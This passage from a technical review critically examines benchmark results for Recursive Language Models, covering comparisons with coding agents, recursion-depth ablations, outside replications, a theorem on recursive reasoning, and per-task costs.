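GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because it can't accept an input of that size. Some CodeQA repositories were also too long for it, which explains much of its 24.0. Any method that gets around the input limit will beat a plain call on these two benchmarks. OOLONG is a fairer comparison, because its inputs take up only about half of GPT-5's context window. The RLM scored 12 points more on it, which equals six of the 50 tasks. A gap of that size could fairly easily be chance if the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, but both methods had the same 50 tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

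The compaction agent did much better than GPT-5 alone on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, write the agent's summaries and used GPT-5 only for the final answer, because summarising millions of tokens with GPT-5 would have been extremely expensive. The RLM's sub-calls went to the larger GPT-5-mini. Better summaries might have narrowed the gap between the agent and the RLM, at a higher price.

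The two CodeAct agents keep the document in the context window, which is the first flaw of Algorithm 2. The version with sub-calls therefore failed on BrowseComp-Plus, just as GPT-5 did. The other version, which could search the documents with BM25, scored 51.0.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is the closest match to the RLM because it ran on GPT-5 and kept the document in a file. It scored slightly higher than the RLM on two of the four tests, by one task out of 50 on CodeQA and four questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus. Neither difference is large enough to show that OpenCode is better, but the results give no sign that the RLM is better at finding things in a large collection.

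The January 2026 table shows smaller gains with Qwen3-Coder as the model. The RLM beat compaction by less than seven points on three tests, scoring 56.0 against 50.0 on CodeQA, 44.7 against 38.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, and 48.0 against 44.1 on OOLONG. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored 23.1 against 0.3.

### The medians in the abstract

In the abstract of the May version, Zhang and colleagues give median gains for GPT-5 of 26% over compaction, 130% over CodeAct with sub-calls and 13% over Claude Code. All three can be rebuilt from the scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, the RLM scored 91.3 and compaction 70.5, so the relative gain is

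91.3 / 70.5 − 1 ≈ 30%.

The same sum for each test and each rival gives:

| RLM's gain over | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | 7% | 30% | 22% | over 50,000% | 26% |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 158% | unlimited (rival scored 0) | 40% | 104% | 131% |
| Claude Code | 0% | 9% | 17% | 792% | 13% |
| OpenCode | −3% | −3% | about 7% | 1,108% | about 2% |

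The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so it ignores the best and worst results. It is a sensible choice here because the gain of over 50,000% on OOLONG-Pairs, which comes from dividing by a score of 0.1, would dominate the mean.

The RLM's 13% gain over Claude Code may come partly from the models, because Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 while the RLM ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The models differ less in the comparison with OpenCode, where the median gain falls to about 2%. The remaining difference favors OpenCode, since the RLM used GPT-5-mini for much of its reading. The abstract omits the OpenCode figure, which would have been the smallest gain it reported.

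OOLONG-Pairs accounts for almost all of the RLM's lead over OpenCode. Over all four tests, the RLM averages about 67 points and OpenCode about 54. Without OOLONG-Pairs, both average about 70.

### Why OOLONG-Pairs is different

A coding agent with the file on disk can write the loops that build the pairs, but it has to label the questions by reading them all itself or using keyword rules. Either way some labels will be wrong, and each missing user removes many pairs from the answer. An RLM's code can send every question to a model for labeling, which is almost exactly the procedure that scores well on this test.

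The twelvefold gap between the RLM's 58.0 and OpenCode's 4.8 overstates the RLM's advantage over agents in general. CodeAct, which ran on GPT-5 with the whole file in its context window, scored 24.7 with BM25 search and 28.4 with sub-calls. The RLM scored about twice as high as CodeAct with sub-calls, its best rival on this test. OpenCode likely scored lower than CodeAct because it kept the document in a file, which let it handle inputs of 10 million tokens but may have discouraged it from reading here. At 32,000 tokens the file is short enough to read directly, and an agent that has read it can label the entries without writing keyword rules. The two agents differ in other ways too, so this explanation is not certain.

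GPT-5's score of 0.1 also has more than one cause. A plain model has to both label the questions and write out every pair, and one published run had 8,515 pairs. A model could label nearly all the questions correctly and still fail because it stopped after a few hundred pairs. That failure matters to someone who needs the full list, but it has more to do with long outputs than long inputs.

All 20 queries use the same kind of data and the same six categories. The results show that the RLM is good at labelling many short entries and combining the labels. Comparing pairs of contracts for conflicting clauses would be a different kind of task, because short labels would leave out details the comparison needs, and a model might have to read each pair.

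### How far beyond the context window

In the abstract of the first version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that RLMs handle inputs "up to two orders of magnitude beyond model context windows". For GPT-5, 100 times the window would be 27.2 million tokens, but the longest inputs in the main comparison have 11 million, or 40 times the window. Zhang and colleagues repeated the claim in the January 2026 abstract, then changed it to more than one order of magnitude in the May version. The revised claim is correct, since even the shortest BrowseComp-Plus input is 22 times GPT-5's window.

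The older wording would be literally true for one model in the paper, Qwen3-8B. Its window in these tests was about 32,000 tokens, so the BrowseComp-Plus inputs were about 190 to 340 times as long as its window. Although it could accept these inputs as an RLM, it answered only 2% of the questions correctly, and 14% after training.

The 10-million-token result also comes from a test that needs only a few documents. The tests that depend on nearly every entry used much shorter inputs, of 131,000 and 32,000 tokens in the main comparison. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs on inputs of up to 1,048,576 tokens, just under four times GPT-5's window. The RLM's accuracy fell as the inputs grew, though more slowly than GPT-5's. These experiments are good evidence that an RLM can find things in 10 million tokens, but they don't show that it can accurately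 classify every entry in an input that long.

In the same experiment, the RLM consistently beat plain GPT-5 only on inputs of more than 16,384 tokens, which gives a rough lower limit for when the method is worth using. The model can read shorter inputs directly, and writing code to read them adds chances for error.

*SEER* (2026), a paper from another group, compares its method for compressing text into images with the small Qwen3-8B model that Zhang and colleagues trained to work as an RLM. On seven question-answering tasks from LongBench, the trained RLM scored 42.60, while ordinary Qwen3-8B reading the documents directly scored 52.25. The test used the released software and model, and the only change to the answers was the removal of labels such as "FINAL ANSWER:", which raised the RLM's score. *SEER* does not treat the result as evidence against RLMs in general, because the method's reported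 strengths are on inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The result is still a reason not to use this particular model as an RLM for every task.

### Tests by other groups

Prime Intellect tested its own version of the RLM in January 2026, mainly with GPT-5-mini. It compared the plain model, an RLM, and an RLM given a few lines of advice about the task, using 50 prompts in each of four settings. The company had an interest in the method doing well because it planned to train models as RLMs, but it published several poor results.

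The clearest gain was on the real-data part of OOLONG, which consists of transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. A typical question is how often the players cast a certain spell. The RLM did much better than the plain model on transcripts of around 1.5 million characters, or 300,000 to 400,000 tokens. The plain model was better only on the shortest inputs, and no method worked on longer transcripts. Part of the RLM's gain arose because OpenAI's system rejected prompts that were too long for GPT-5-mini, and each rejection counted as a failure.

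Prime Intellect got a poor result on OOLONG's synthetic data without labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a gain on such data with GPT-5. Prime Intellect used a weaker root model and sampled inputs of many lengths, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Advising the model to rely heavily on sub-calls lowered Prime Intellect's score further.

In the third setting, DeepDive, the model answers obscure questions by searching the web instead of reading one long document. A single web page can take up tens of thousands of tokens. In Prime Intellect's version, only the sub-models can search and open pages, so the root model receives their findings but none of the raw text. GPT-5-mini did worse this way than with ordinary search tools until the prompt included advice to split each question into smaller ones and assign them to sub-models.

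The same advice had unpredictable effects on other models. GLM 4.6, an open model, scored nearly twice as high on DeepDive as an RLM without advice as it did on its own. With the advice that had helped GPT-5-mini, it scored just over half of what it did on its own, because it almost stopped making sub-calls. The smaller GLM 4.5 Air did worse on DeepDive as an RLM than on its own. Fifty prompts per setting is a small sample, but differences as large as GLM 4.6's are unlikely to be noise. A user who switches models can't assume that the RLM will still help.

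*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, June 2026) reports that the RLM scored lower than a coding agent on OOLONG. The comparison used 199 questions about synthetic data, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. With GPT-5 as the model, a plain call scored 59.22%, an RLM 64.38%, OpenAI's coding agent Codex 71.75% and the paper's own system 81.36%. In that system, the main agent writes a script that launches many agents in parallel, each of which can read files, run code and launch more agents.

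These scores should be read with caution because Lumer and colleagues ran only their own system and took the other three scores from an earlier paper by Cao and colleagues. They also describe the RLM as unable to run code or open files. That is true of the plain models that an RLM calls, but the root model does nearly all its work by running code, so either the description is imprecise or the earlier paper tested something less than a full RLM. The mix of lengths also matters because nine of the 13 length groups fit in GPT-5's window, and five of those are no longer than about 16,000 tokens, where Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from RLMs.

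Like an RLM, the winning system launches model calls from code, and the number of calls can grow with the input. But its calls go to agents with tools, while a depth-one RLM calls a plain model. If the score of 81.36% holds up, it supports making model calls from code and suggests that plain models are not the best choice for those calls. The length groups are too small to show at which lengths the gain arises. At a million tokens, the system scored 53.3% on about 15 questions, with a confidence interval from 26.7% to 80.0%.

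### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from August 2025, so the main comparison uses models more than a year old. Many CodeQA repositories that were too long for GPT-5 would fit in the million-token windows of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. A plain call to a current model would probably score far above 24.0 on CodeQA, and the gap on OOLONG may also have changed.

The November 2026 paper by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab is the closest thing to an update. They ran GPT-6 Astra as an RLM, but only as a reference line in plots about training smaller models. The plots don't show GPT-6 Astra without the RLM method for comparison. Their full comparison uses Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, on eight benchmarks. It includes Pi, a coding agent that keeps the document in a file and can hand work to sub-agents. None of the systems had extra training for the task.

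| Test | Approximate tokens | Plain model | Pi | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongReason | 118,000 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| LooGLE v2 | 675,000 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| CTC-Bench | 32,000 to 1 million | 7.9 | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, full collection | 456 million | 0.0 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| OOLONG, real data | 175,000 | 20.7 | 16.8 | 33.3 |
| CorpusQA | 451,000 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 48.4 |
| OBLIQ-Bench, mathematics | 278,000 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 13.5 |
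| ExpertLongBench | 31,000 | 58.2 | 38.2 | 53.1 |
| Average | | 30.5 | 34.9 | 46.1 |

The RLM had the best score on five of the eight tests and the best average by 11 points. In some ways this is stronger evidence than the GPT-5 comparison, because the tests are more varied, BrowseComp-Plus has all 830 questions and its whole collection, and every system in the table uses the same model. CTC-Bench, by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, includes tasks such as grouping texts and finding contradictions among them, so it is an outside check on the kind of ability OOLONG-Pairs measures. The RLM again did best, but at 19.1 it still failed most of the time.

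The plain model won on ExpertLongBench, which has the shortest inputs and asks for long expert reports, and on the OBLIQ-Bench task, where keywords help little. Pi won on LooGLE v2 by ten points but scored almost zero on CTC-Bench and OBLIQ-Bench, well below the same model without an agent, which suggests that Pi was a weak opponent on those tasks. The RLM's inventors chose and ran all the systems. A comparison with OpenCode, their strongest rival in May, would have been more informative.

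The order reversed with an older and weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The plain model averaged 22.6, Pi 19.0 and the RLM 15.3. On LongReason, the RLM scored 18 points lower than the plain model. The RLM requires a model to plan and write code before it can read any of the document, which lowers the scores of models that do these things badly.

### Context Language Models

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, argue that RLMs solve only half of the problem. An RLM controls what enters the root model's context window, but whatever the root model prints stays in its history. In an ordinary agent, the context *c* at each step is the previous context with the model's new output added at the end:

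*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *f*(*c*ₜ).

A Context Language Model (CLM) can replace the whole context with anything it likes:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ).

The researchers copy the model's context into a file that the model can edit with ordinary commands, and the model continues from the edited version on the next turn. In one run, the model wrote a function that shortened old search results to a single line and used it 37 times. In another, it kept a scoreboard of its sub-agents and updated it in place 163 times, while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

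Shao and colleagues compared several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, using the open model Qwen3.6-27B with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. The CLM answered 59.4% of the questions correctly. That is 11.4% higher in relative terms than the next best method, Codex-style compaction, which scored about 53.3%. The RLM was also tested, so it can't have scored higher than compaction.

The two experiments share little except the questions, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-5 results, where the RLM beat compaction by 91.3 to 70.5. In the GPT-5 experiment, Zhang and colleagues put 1,000 documents in a Python variable at the start. In the CLM experiment, a search tool returned documents a few at a time, so there was no long prompt to keep out of the context. Instead, the record of searches and pages read grew. One page could take up 8,192 tokens and the working budget was 23,560, so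 three long pages were enough to exceed it. An RLM could limit this growth by saving each page in a variable and printing only the useful part, but the root model has to choose to do this before it prints a page, because it can't remove the text afterwards.

The researchers also built ContextBench, four simple tasks that test how a model manages its context. In one, the model receives batches of 100 keys, each with a value of 24 random words, and must later repeat particular values exactly. The total input can reach 24 times the context limit, or about 786,000 tokens. They tested every method with GPT-5.4 and gave each one written advice suited to its tools, which for the RLM was to save the values in a Python dictionary. No existing method was perfect on these tasks. The design puts RLMs at a disadvantage because every batch arrives as a message that goes straight into the context before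 the program can put it in a variable.

Shao and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. A model could keep a large archive in a Python variable, as an RLM does, and also delete printed passages from its context once it is done with them. That would suit long research jobs, where the model starts with a large archive and keeps finding more material.

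## Whether recursion or the Python environment brings the gains

To test whether an RLM's scores come from the Python session or from the sub-calls, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder with maximum recursion depths from zero to three. At depth zero there are no sub-calls, so any lead over the plain model comes from the session. Comparing depth one with depth zero shows what sub-calls add. Depths two and three show whether giving the called models their own Python sessions helps.

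### Scores at each depth

| Setup | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
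| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5, the Python session accounts for nearly all the gain on the two tests where the plain model often couldn't accept the input. It brings 34 of the 38 points gained at recursion depth one on CodeQA, and 88.0 of the 91.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The answers in both tests are in a few documents or files, which a keyword search can often find.

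On OOLONG, the Python session alone didn't help GPT-5. With the session but no sub-calls (depth zero), it scored 36.0, below the plain model's 44.0. Adding sub-calls raised the score by 20 points. Without them, GPT-5 has to sort thousands of questions with keyword rules or print them and read them itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the session is necessary for long inputs, while sub-calls help most when nearly every part of the input matters.

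OOLONG-Pairs is the only test on which GPT-5 kept improving substantially beyond depth one, with its score rising from 58.0 to 76.0. If wrong and missing users are equally common, this means it found about 87% of the right users instead of about 76%, so the share it missed fell by nearly half. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the improvement. It may help that GPT-5-mini, which handles the sub-calls, gets its own Python session at depth two, so it can count its labels and redo a batch that is missing one.

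Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score falls with each increase in depth, from 66.0 to 44.0, but its score on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests search over a large collection, rises from 44.7 at depth one to 68.0 at depth two. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors for the model's lower average at greater depths. That average falls only from 43.0 at depth one to 41.5 at depth three, because a 24-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus offsets most of the losses on the other tests. Syntax errors may explain those losses, but they can't explain the large gain on BrowseComp-Plus.

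The depths also use different prompts, with examples of printing and keyword search at depth zero and examples of splitting a text and sending out the pieces at depth one. Some of the 20 points may come from these examples, since worked examples greatly improved GPT-5's OOLONG results in a separate experiment. The depth is also a maximum, so a model allowed to go three levels deep can still make only plain calls.

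### Which differences could be chance

The standard error of a percentage score is a rough measure of how much it would vary with a different sample of tasks. For a score of 50% on 50 tasks it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so it has to reach about 20 points, or two standard errors, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the standard error of one score is about 4 points near 50% and a little over 2 points near 90%. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries, but a query can earn any score from 0 to 100, which makes the error harder to estimate. It can be at most about 11 points.

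| Change in depth | Difference in points | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, 1 to 2 | +23.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG, 1 to 2 | −22.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, 0 to 3 | −22.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, 0 to 3 | +32.1 | at least 2.2 |
| GPT-5 on OOLONG, 0 to 1 | +20.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, 1 to 3 | +18.0 | at least 1.2 |
| GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0 to 3 | +4.0 | 1.2 |
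| Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, 0 to 1 | −10.0 | 1.0 |

These error estimates assume that each score came from a separate sample of tasks. All depths used the same tasks, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

Five of the differences between depths reach two standard errors. But two models, four tests and four depths give 48 possible comparisons, and about two of them would reach that size by chance. Only Qwen3-Coder's gain on BrowseComp-Plus is large enough to be convincing on its own. GPT-5's gain on OOLONG is borderline, though sub-calls should bring that kind of gain on a labelling task. Its gain on OOLONG-Pairs is also more credible because the score rose with each increase in depth. GPT-5's CodeQA score changed by two to four tasks out of 50, which is well within chance.

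### Why depth zero beats coding agents on OOLONG-Pairs

At depth zero, where an RLM makes no sub-calls, the RLM with GPT-5 scored 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs. OpenCode scored 4.8 and Claude Code scored 6.5 with the document in a file. Sub-calls can't explain this gap, because the RLM made none. Keeping the document out of the context window can't explain it either, because all three systems did that.

The most likely explanation is the length of the answer. Even at depth zero, an RLM can return the list of pairs from a variable, while a coding agent normally has to write it out. If the right answer has 8,515 pairs and an agent labels every question correctly but writes out only 209 pairs, it finds 2.5% of them and gets an F1 score of 4.8, the same as OpenCode's. If it writes out 1,200 pairs, it scores about 25, close to the 24.7 of CodeAct with BM25 search. Nobody has published how many pairs the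 agents actually wrote, so these figures show only that short lists could produce such scores.

A program can also score well with poor labels if it returns a complete list of pairs. Suppose a file has 200 users, of whom 131 meet the condition. A program that returned all 19,900 possible pairs without labeling anything would include every correct pair, and 43% of its list would be right, for an F1 score of 60. Poor labels lower the score much more on queries with "exactly one" or "exactly two" conditions, but 11 of the 20 queries have neither. Keyword rules can also do better than guessing on this data, since "How many" questions are usually about a number and "Who" questions about a person.

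The OOLONG scores support this explanation, because OOLONG uses the same kind of data but has short answers. GPT-5 at depth zero scored 36.0, below both OpenCode (about 52) and Claude Code (48.0). Qwen3-Coder fits the pattern less well, because at depth zero it beat OpenCode running on the same model by 43.5 to 24.0, even though answer length can't have mattered on OOLONG. A direct test would be to have the coding agents save their pairs to a file and then to grade that file, as Zhang and colleagues did for the RLM in their experiment on long reasoning problems.

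### A reproduction with open models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Daren Wang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong repeated two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang used the published RLM software and added a recursion depth of two, which Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested. Wang ran each setup once, on 20 tasks.

| Setup | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
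|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The running times are the clearest evidence. By itself, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH task, compared with 89.3 seconds at depth one and 344.5 seconds at depth two.

The accuracy figures are less conclusive. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek got 20 of 20 tasks right as a plain model, 17 at depth one and 14 at depth two. A gap as large as the one between the plain model and depth two would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The evidence for a difference between depth one and depth two is much weaker. Across both models and both tests, the average score on 80 tasks falls from 69% at depth one to 62% at depth two, a drop of less than one standard error. The experiment therefore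 gives some evidence that the RLM method hurts accuracy on easy tasks, but little evidence that a second level of recursion lowers it further.

DeepSeek's gain on OOLONG, from 0.0 to 42.1, is overstated. Wang says in an appendix that the plain model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required form, such as "Answer: number", so the grader gave it no credit. The true gain is unknown, and there may have been none. The appendix describes the problem as a formatting failure "under recursive abstraction", although the plain model used no recursion.

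Every Kimi K2 run at depths one and two failed at first because the model put markers around its reasoning, which kept the RLM software from finding its code and answers. Wang fixed this by changing the software to remove the reasoning before looking for the answer, but other format errors remained. After 1,223.6 seconds, one Kimi run returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer itself.

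The S-NIAH questions may have had a fault too. In one published failure, DeepSeek at depth two was asked for the special magic numbers "for unknown" in the text. Questions in this test normally include a particular word, so "unknown" looks like a blank that the script failed to fill in. A plain model reading the text would still find the one magic number it contains, but code that searches for "unknown" would probably find nothing. DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which it must have learned in training. Wang attributes this to deep recursion. If the other questions had the same blank, that fault could explain much of the drop on S-NIAH.

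Wang's OOLONG inputs were also short, between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the main RLM experiments. In one DeepSeek run, the tally included only four abbreviations and three entities, so that file must have been quite small. Kimi K2's drop from 86.6 to 60.0 therefore fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 did not consistently benefit from the RLM method on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens.

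### Running the task eight times

Keivan Alizadeh, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple make the most direct case against recursion in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, also from March 2026. They argue that an RLM's result depends heavily on the plan it happens to choose, and that choosing well among several runs matters more than sub-calls. Their method, self-reflective program search (SRLM), works as follows:

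1. The model attempts the task eight times in parallel, each time with its own Python session. There is one version of the method with sub-calls and one without.
2. At every step of a run, the model also states how confident it is, on a scale up to 100.
3. When the runs have finished, the program finds the most common answer and keeps only the runs that gave it.
4. The program scores each remaining run by its length and confidence, and returns the answer of the run with the highest score.

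If a run has *L* tokens in total and the model's confidence at step *t* was *c*ₜ, the score is

*s* = *L* × Σ ln(*c*ₜ/100).

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the score is at most zero, and the best run is closest to zero. Suppose one run took two steps and 4,000 tokens, with confidences of 90 and 80. Its score is 4,000 × (−0.329), or about −1,314. Another took three steps and 9,000 tokens, with a confidence of 95 each time, and scores 9,000 × (−0.154), or about −1,385. The program picks the shorter run even though its confidences were lower. The score penalizes length because models tend to write more when they are unsure.

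However, unless two or more answers tie for most common, all the runs left after step 3 gave the same answer. Step 4 can therefore change the result only when there is a tie, so the formulas describe a majority vote with a tie-break. Ties could be frequent on counting tasks, where eight runs may produce eight different totals. But Alizadeh and colleagues report that voting, confidence and length work better together than any one of them alone. Either ties were common in their tests or their code does something that isn't in the formulas.

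The advertised gain of up to 22% over RLMs comes from Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 37.1 to 59.7, an increase of 22.6 percentage points, or 61% in relative terms. The other five combinations of model and test gained 5.1 to 12.5 points. The two methods are compared at about the same running time but not the same amount of computing, since eight parallel runs take little longer than one but use roughly eight times as many tokens.

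### What sub-calls add in the Apple tests

Alizadeh and colleagues base part of their case on the gains from the Python session. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0 by itself, 53.8 as an RLM without sub-calls and 59.8 with them, so the session accounted for about 34 of the 40 points gained. They also note that SRLM without sub-calls can match or beat an ordinary RLM with them. It scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and test, including 94.6 to 86.0 with GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus. But SRLM gets eight runs and the ordinary RLM gets one, so the comparison shows that repeated attempts can add more than sub-calls do, without establishing that sub-calls add little.

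A fairer comparison adds sub-calls while keeping the number of runs the same. The changes in score, in points, were:

| Model and test | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues, RLM | Alizadeh and colleagues, SRLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
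| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 | +5.9 |

OOLONG is the only test on which sub-calls helped in every case. On CodeQA, the two groups got opposite results with both models, which suggests the effect there is small and mostly noise.

The Apple results also suggest that GPT-5's true gain from sub-calls on OOLONG is well below the 20 points Zhang and colleagues found. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 36.0 without sub-calls and 56.0 at depth one. In the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, it scored 50.5 and 53.0. The Apple figures are probably less affected by luck in individual runs, because they seem to be averages. CodeQA has 50 tasks marked right or wrong, so a single run can only score an even percentage, and Apple's 59.5 must be an average over several runs.

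Alizadeh and colleagues also ran all of LongBench-v2, whose 503 questions cover conversations, documents and tables as well as code. Sub-calls helped more with code and structured data than with conversations and documents. The researchers suggest that writing code to search a text works less well when the answer depends on understanding all of it. They also found that RLMs often scored below the plain model on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues reported a much lower threshold for GPT-5, 16,384 tokens.

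The Apple researchers' conclusion that recursion is not the main driver holds for the tests they ran, but they did not run OOLONG-Pairs or go beyond depth one. In the data that Zhang and colleagues added in May 2026, the largest gains from recursion came on that benchmark or at greater depths. From depth zero to depth three, GPT-5's score rose from 43.9 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, and Qwen3-Coder's rose from 46.0 to 68.7 on BrowseComp-Plus. The Apple experiments could not have found gains like these, though without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of either would hold up.

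### A theorem about deep recursion

Recursion also has theoretical support. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that a model that can call itself to any depth needs far less context than one that does all its work in a single text. Their model has only two tools. With `call`, it pauses its work and starts a copy of itself with an empty context and a smaller question. With `return`, the copy sends back its answer and discards its working. The copy can make calls too, so a long chain of paused contexts may build up, but the model reads only the active one.

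Let *n* be the length of the input and *S* the longest active context, in tokens. The main theorem states that, for any *S* of at least *n*,

TIME(2^O(*S*)) ⊆ RM(O(*S*), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with an active context proportional to *S* and no limit on call depth or total tokens. Every problem in the first set is also in the second.

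A model without recursion has to write all its working in one context, so a million-step computation takes roughly a million tokens. In the recursive version, each context holds the input and a few numbers that identify one small part of the computation. A step number up to a million takes only 20 binary digits. For example, a call might compute the symbol in memory cell 12 at step 1,000. That symbol depends only on the contents of cells 11, 12 and 13 at step 999, so the call makes a further call for each of them.

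This example also shows how many calls recursion can require. The chain of calls may have as many levels as the computation has steps. If every call makes three more, 20 steps already require 3²⁰ calls, or about 3.5 billion. Saving the answers to earlier calls avoids most of this repetition, but the basic model doesn't save them. The theorem also assumes that every call gives the right answer. It proves that a suitable model exists, but not that training will produce one.

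For long documents, the theorem's most important assumption is that *S* is at least *n*, meaning the active context can hold the whole input. RLMs are meant for inputs that don't fit. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't help a model find a needle in a haystack until the model has a way to get the relevant text into its context. In an RLM, the Python session provides that access. The theorem is about long reasoning, and it doesn't show that recursion helps a model read a document longer than its context window.

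A second theorem shows that recursion is no more powerful than compaction if the depth of calls has a fixed limit. (The Stanford slides on RLMs give a smaller limit for one level of calls, about *S*² steps. The limits probably differ because Yang and colleagues let the calling model forget each request, so its context doesn't fill up.) Yang and colleagues apply the theorem to the depth-one RLM, and depths two and three are fixed limits as well. The proof that deep recursion is more powerful therefore can't explain why GPT-5 improved on OOLONG-Pairs between depths one and three.

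An RLM can still outperform compaction in practice, despite the second theorem. GPT-5 scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs as a depth-one RLM and 0.1 with compaction. The theorem limits a call's controlling program to storing about *S* tokens in total, while an RLM's Python session can hold a document and a set of results many times longer than that. Code in the session can also run a loop indefinitely without any recursion. Much of an RLM's extra power comes from the session, both in theory and in most of the test scores.

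Yang and colleagues also tested recursion by training small models to use it. The fairest comparison used Go positions on a four-by-four board. The same small model learned from the same solved games in three formats and had to reproduce the full search for a winning line of play. On searches longer than those in training, it succeeded 38.5% of the time with recursion, 5.6% with a method that erases old working and keeps summaries, and 1.0% with all its working in one context. Across 10,000 test positions of ordinary length, the longest active contexts were 54, 595 and 16,356 tokens respectively. The model named the right result on at least 96% of those positions in all three formats, so recursion made a much bigger difference to the working than to the final answer.

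## Cost, running time and the risks of running the code

Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of RLMs as comparable to that of other methods. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, a query cost $0.99 on average at a recursion depth of one. They estimate that reading all 6 to 11 million tokens once with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75. That estimate covers only the input, and nobody ran the comparison because the documents are too long for one call. It still suggests that an RLM usually answers without reading everything.

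### Average costs

The average costs per task with GPT-5, including sub-calls, were:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | $0.13 | too long | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| Compaction | $1.31 | $0.57 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Claude Code, document in a file | $1.25 | $2.03 | $0.98 | $2.99 |
| RLM, depth 0 | $0.18 | $0.44 | $0.37 | $0.69 |
| RLM, depth 1 | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |
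| RLM, depth 3 | $0.15 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.39 |

At depth one, the RLM cost three times as much as a plain call on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. These costs are "comparable" only in that they are of the same order of magnitude. Claude Code cost more on every test, but it ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so part of that gap reflects Anthropic's prices. Zhang and colleagues give no costs for OpenCode, the RLM's strongest rival.

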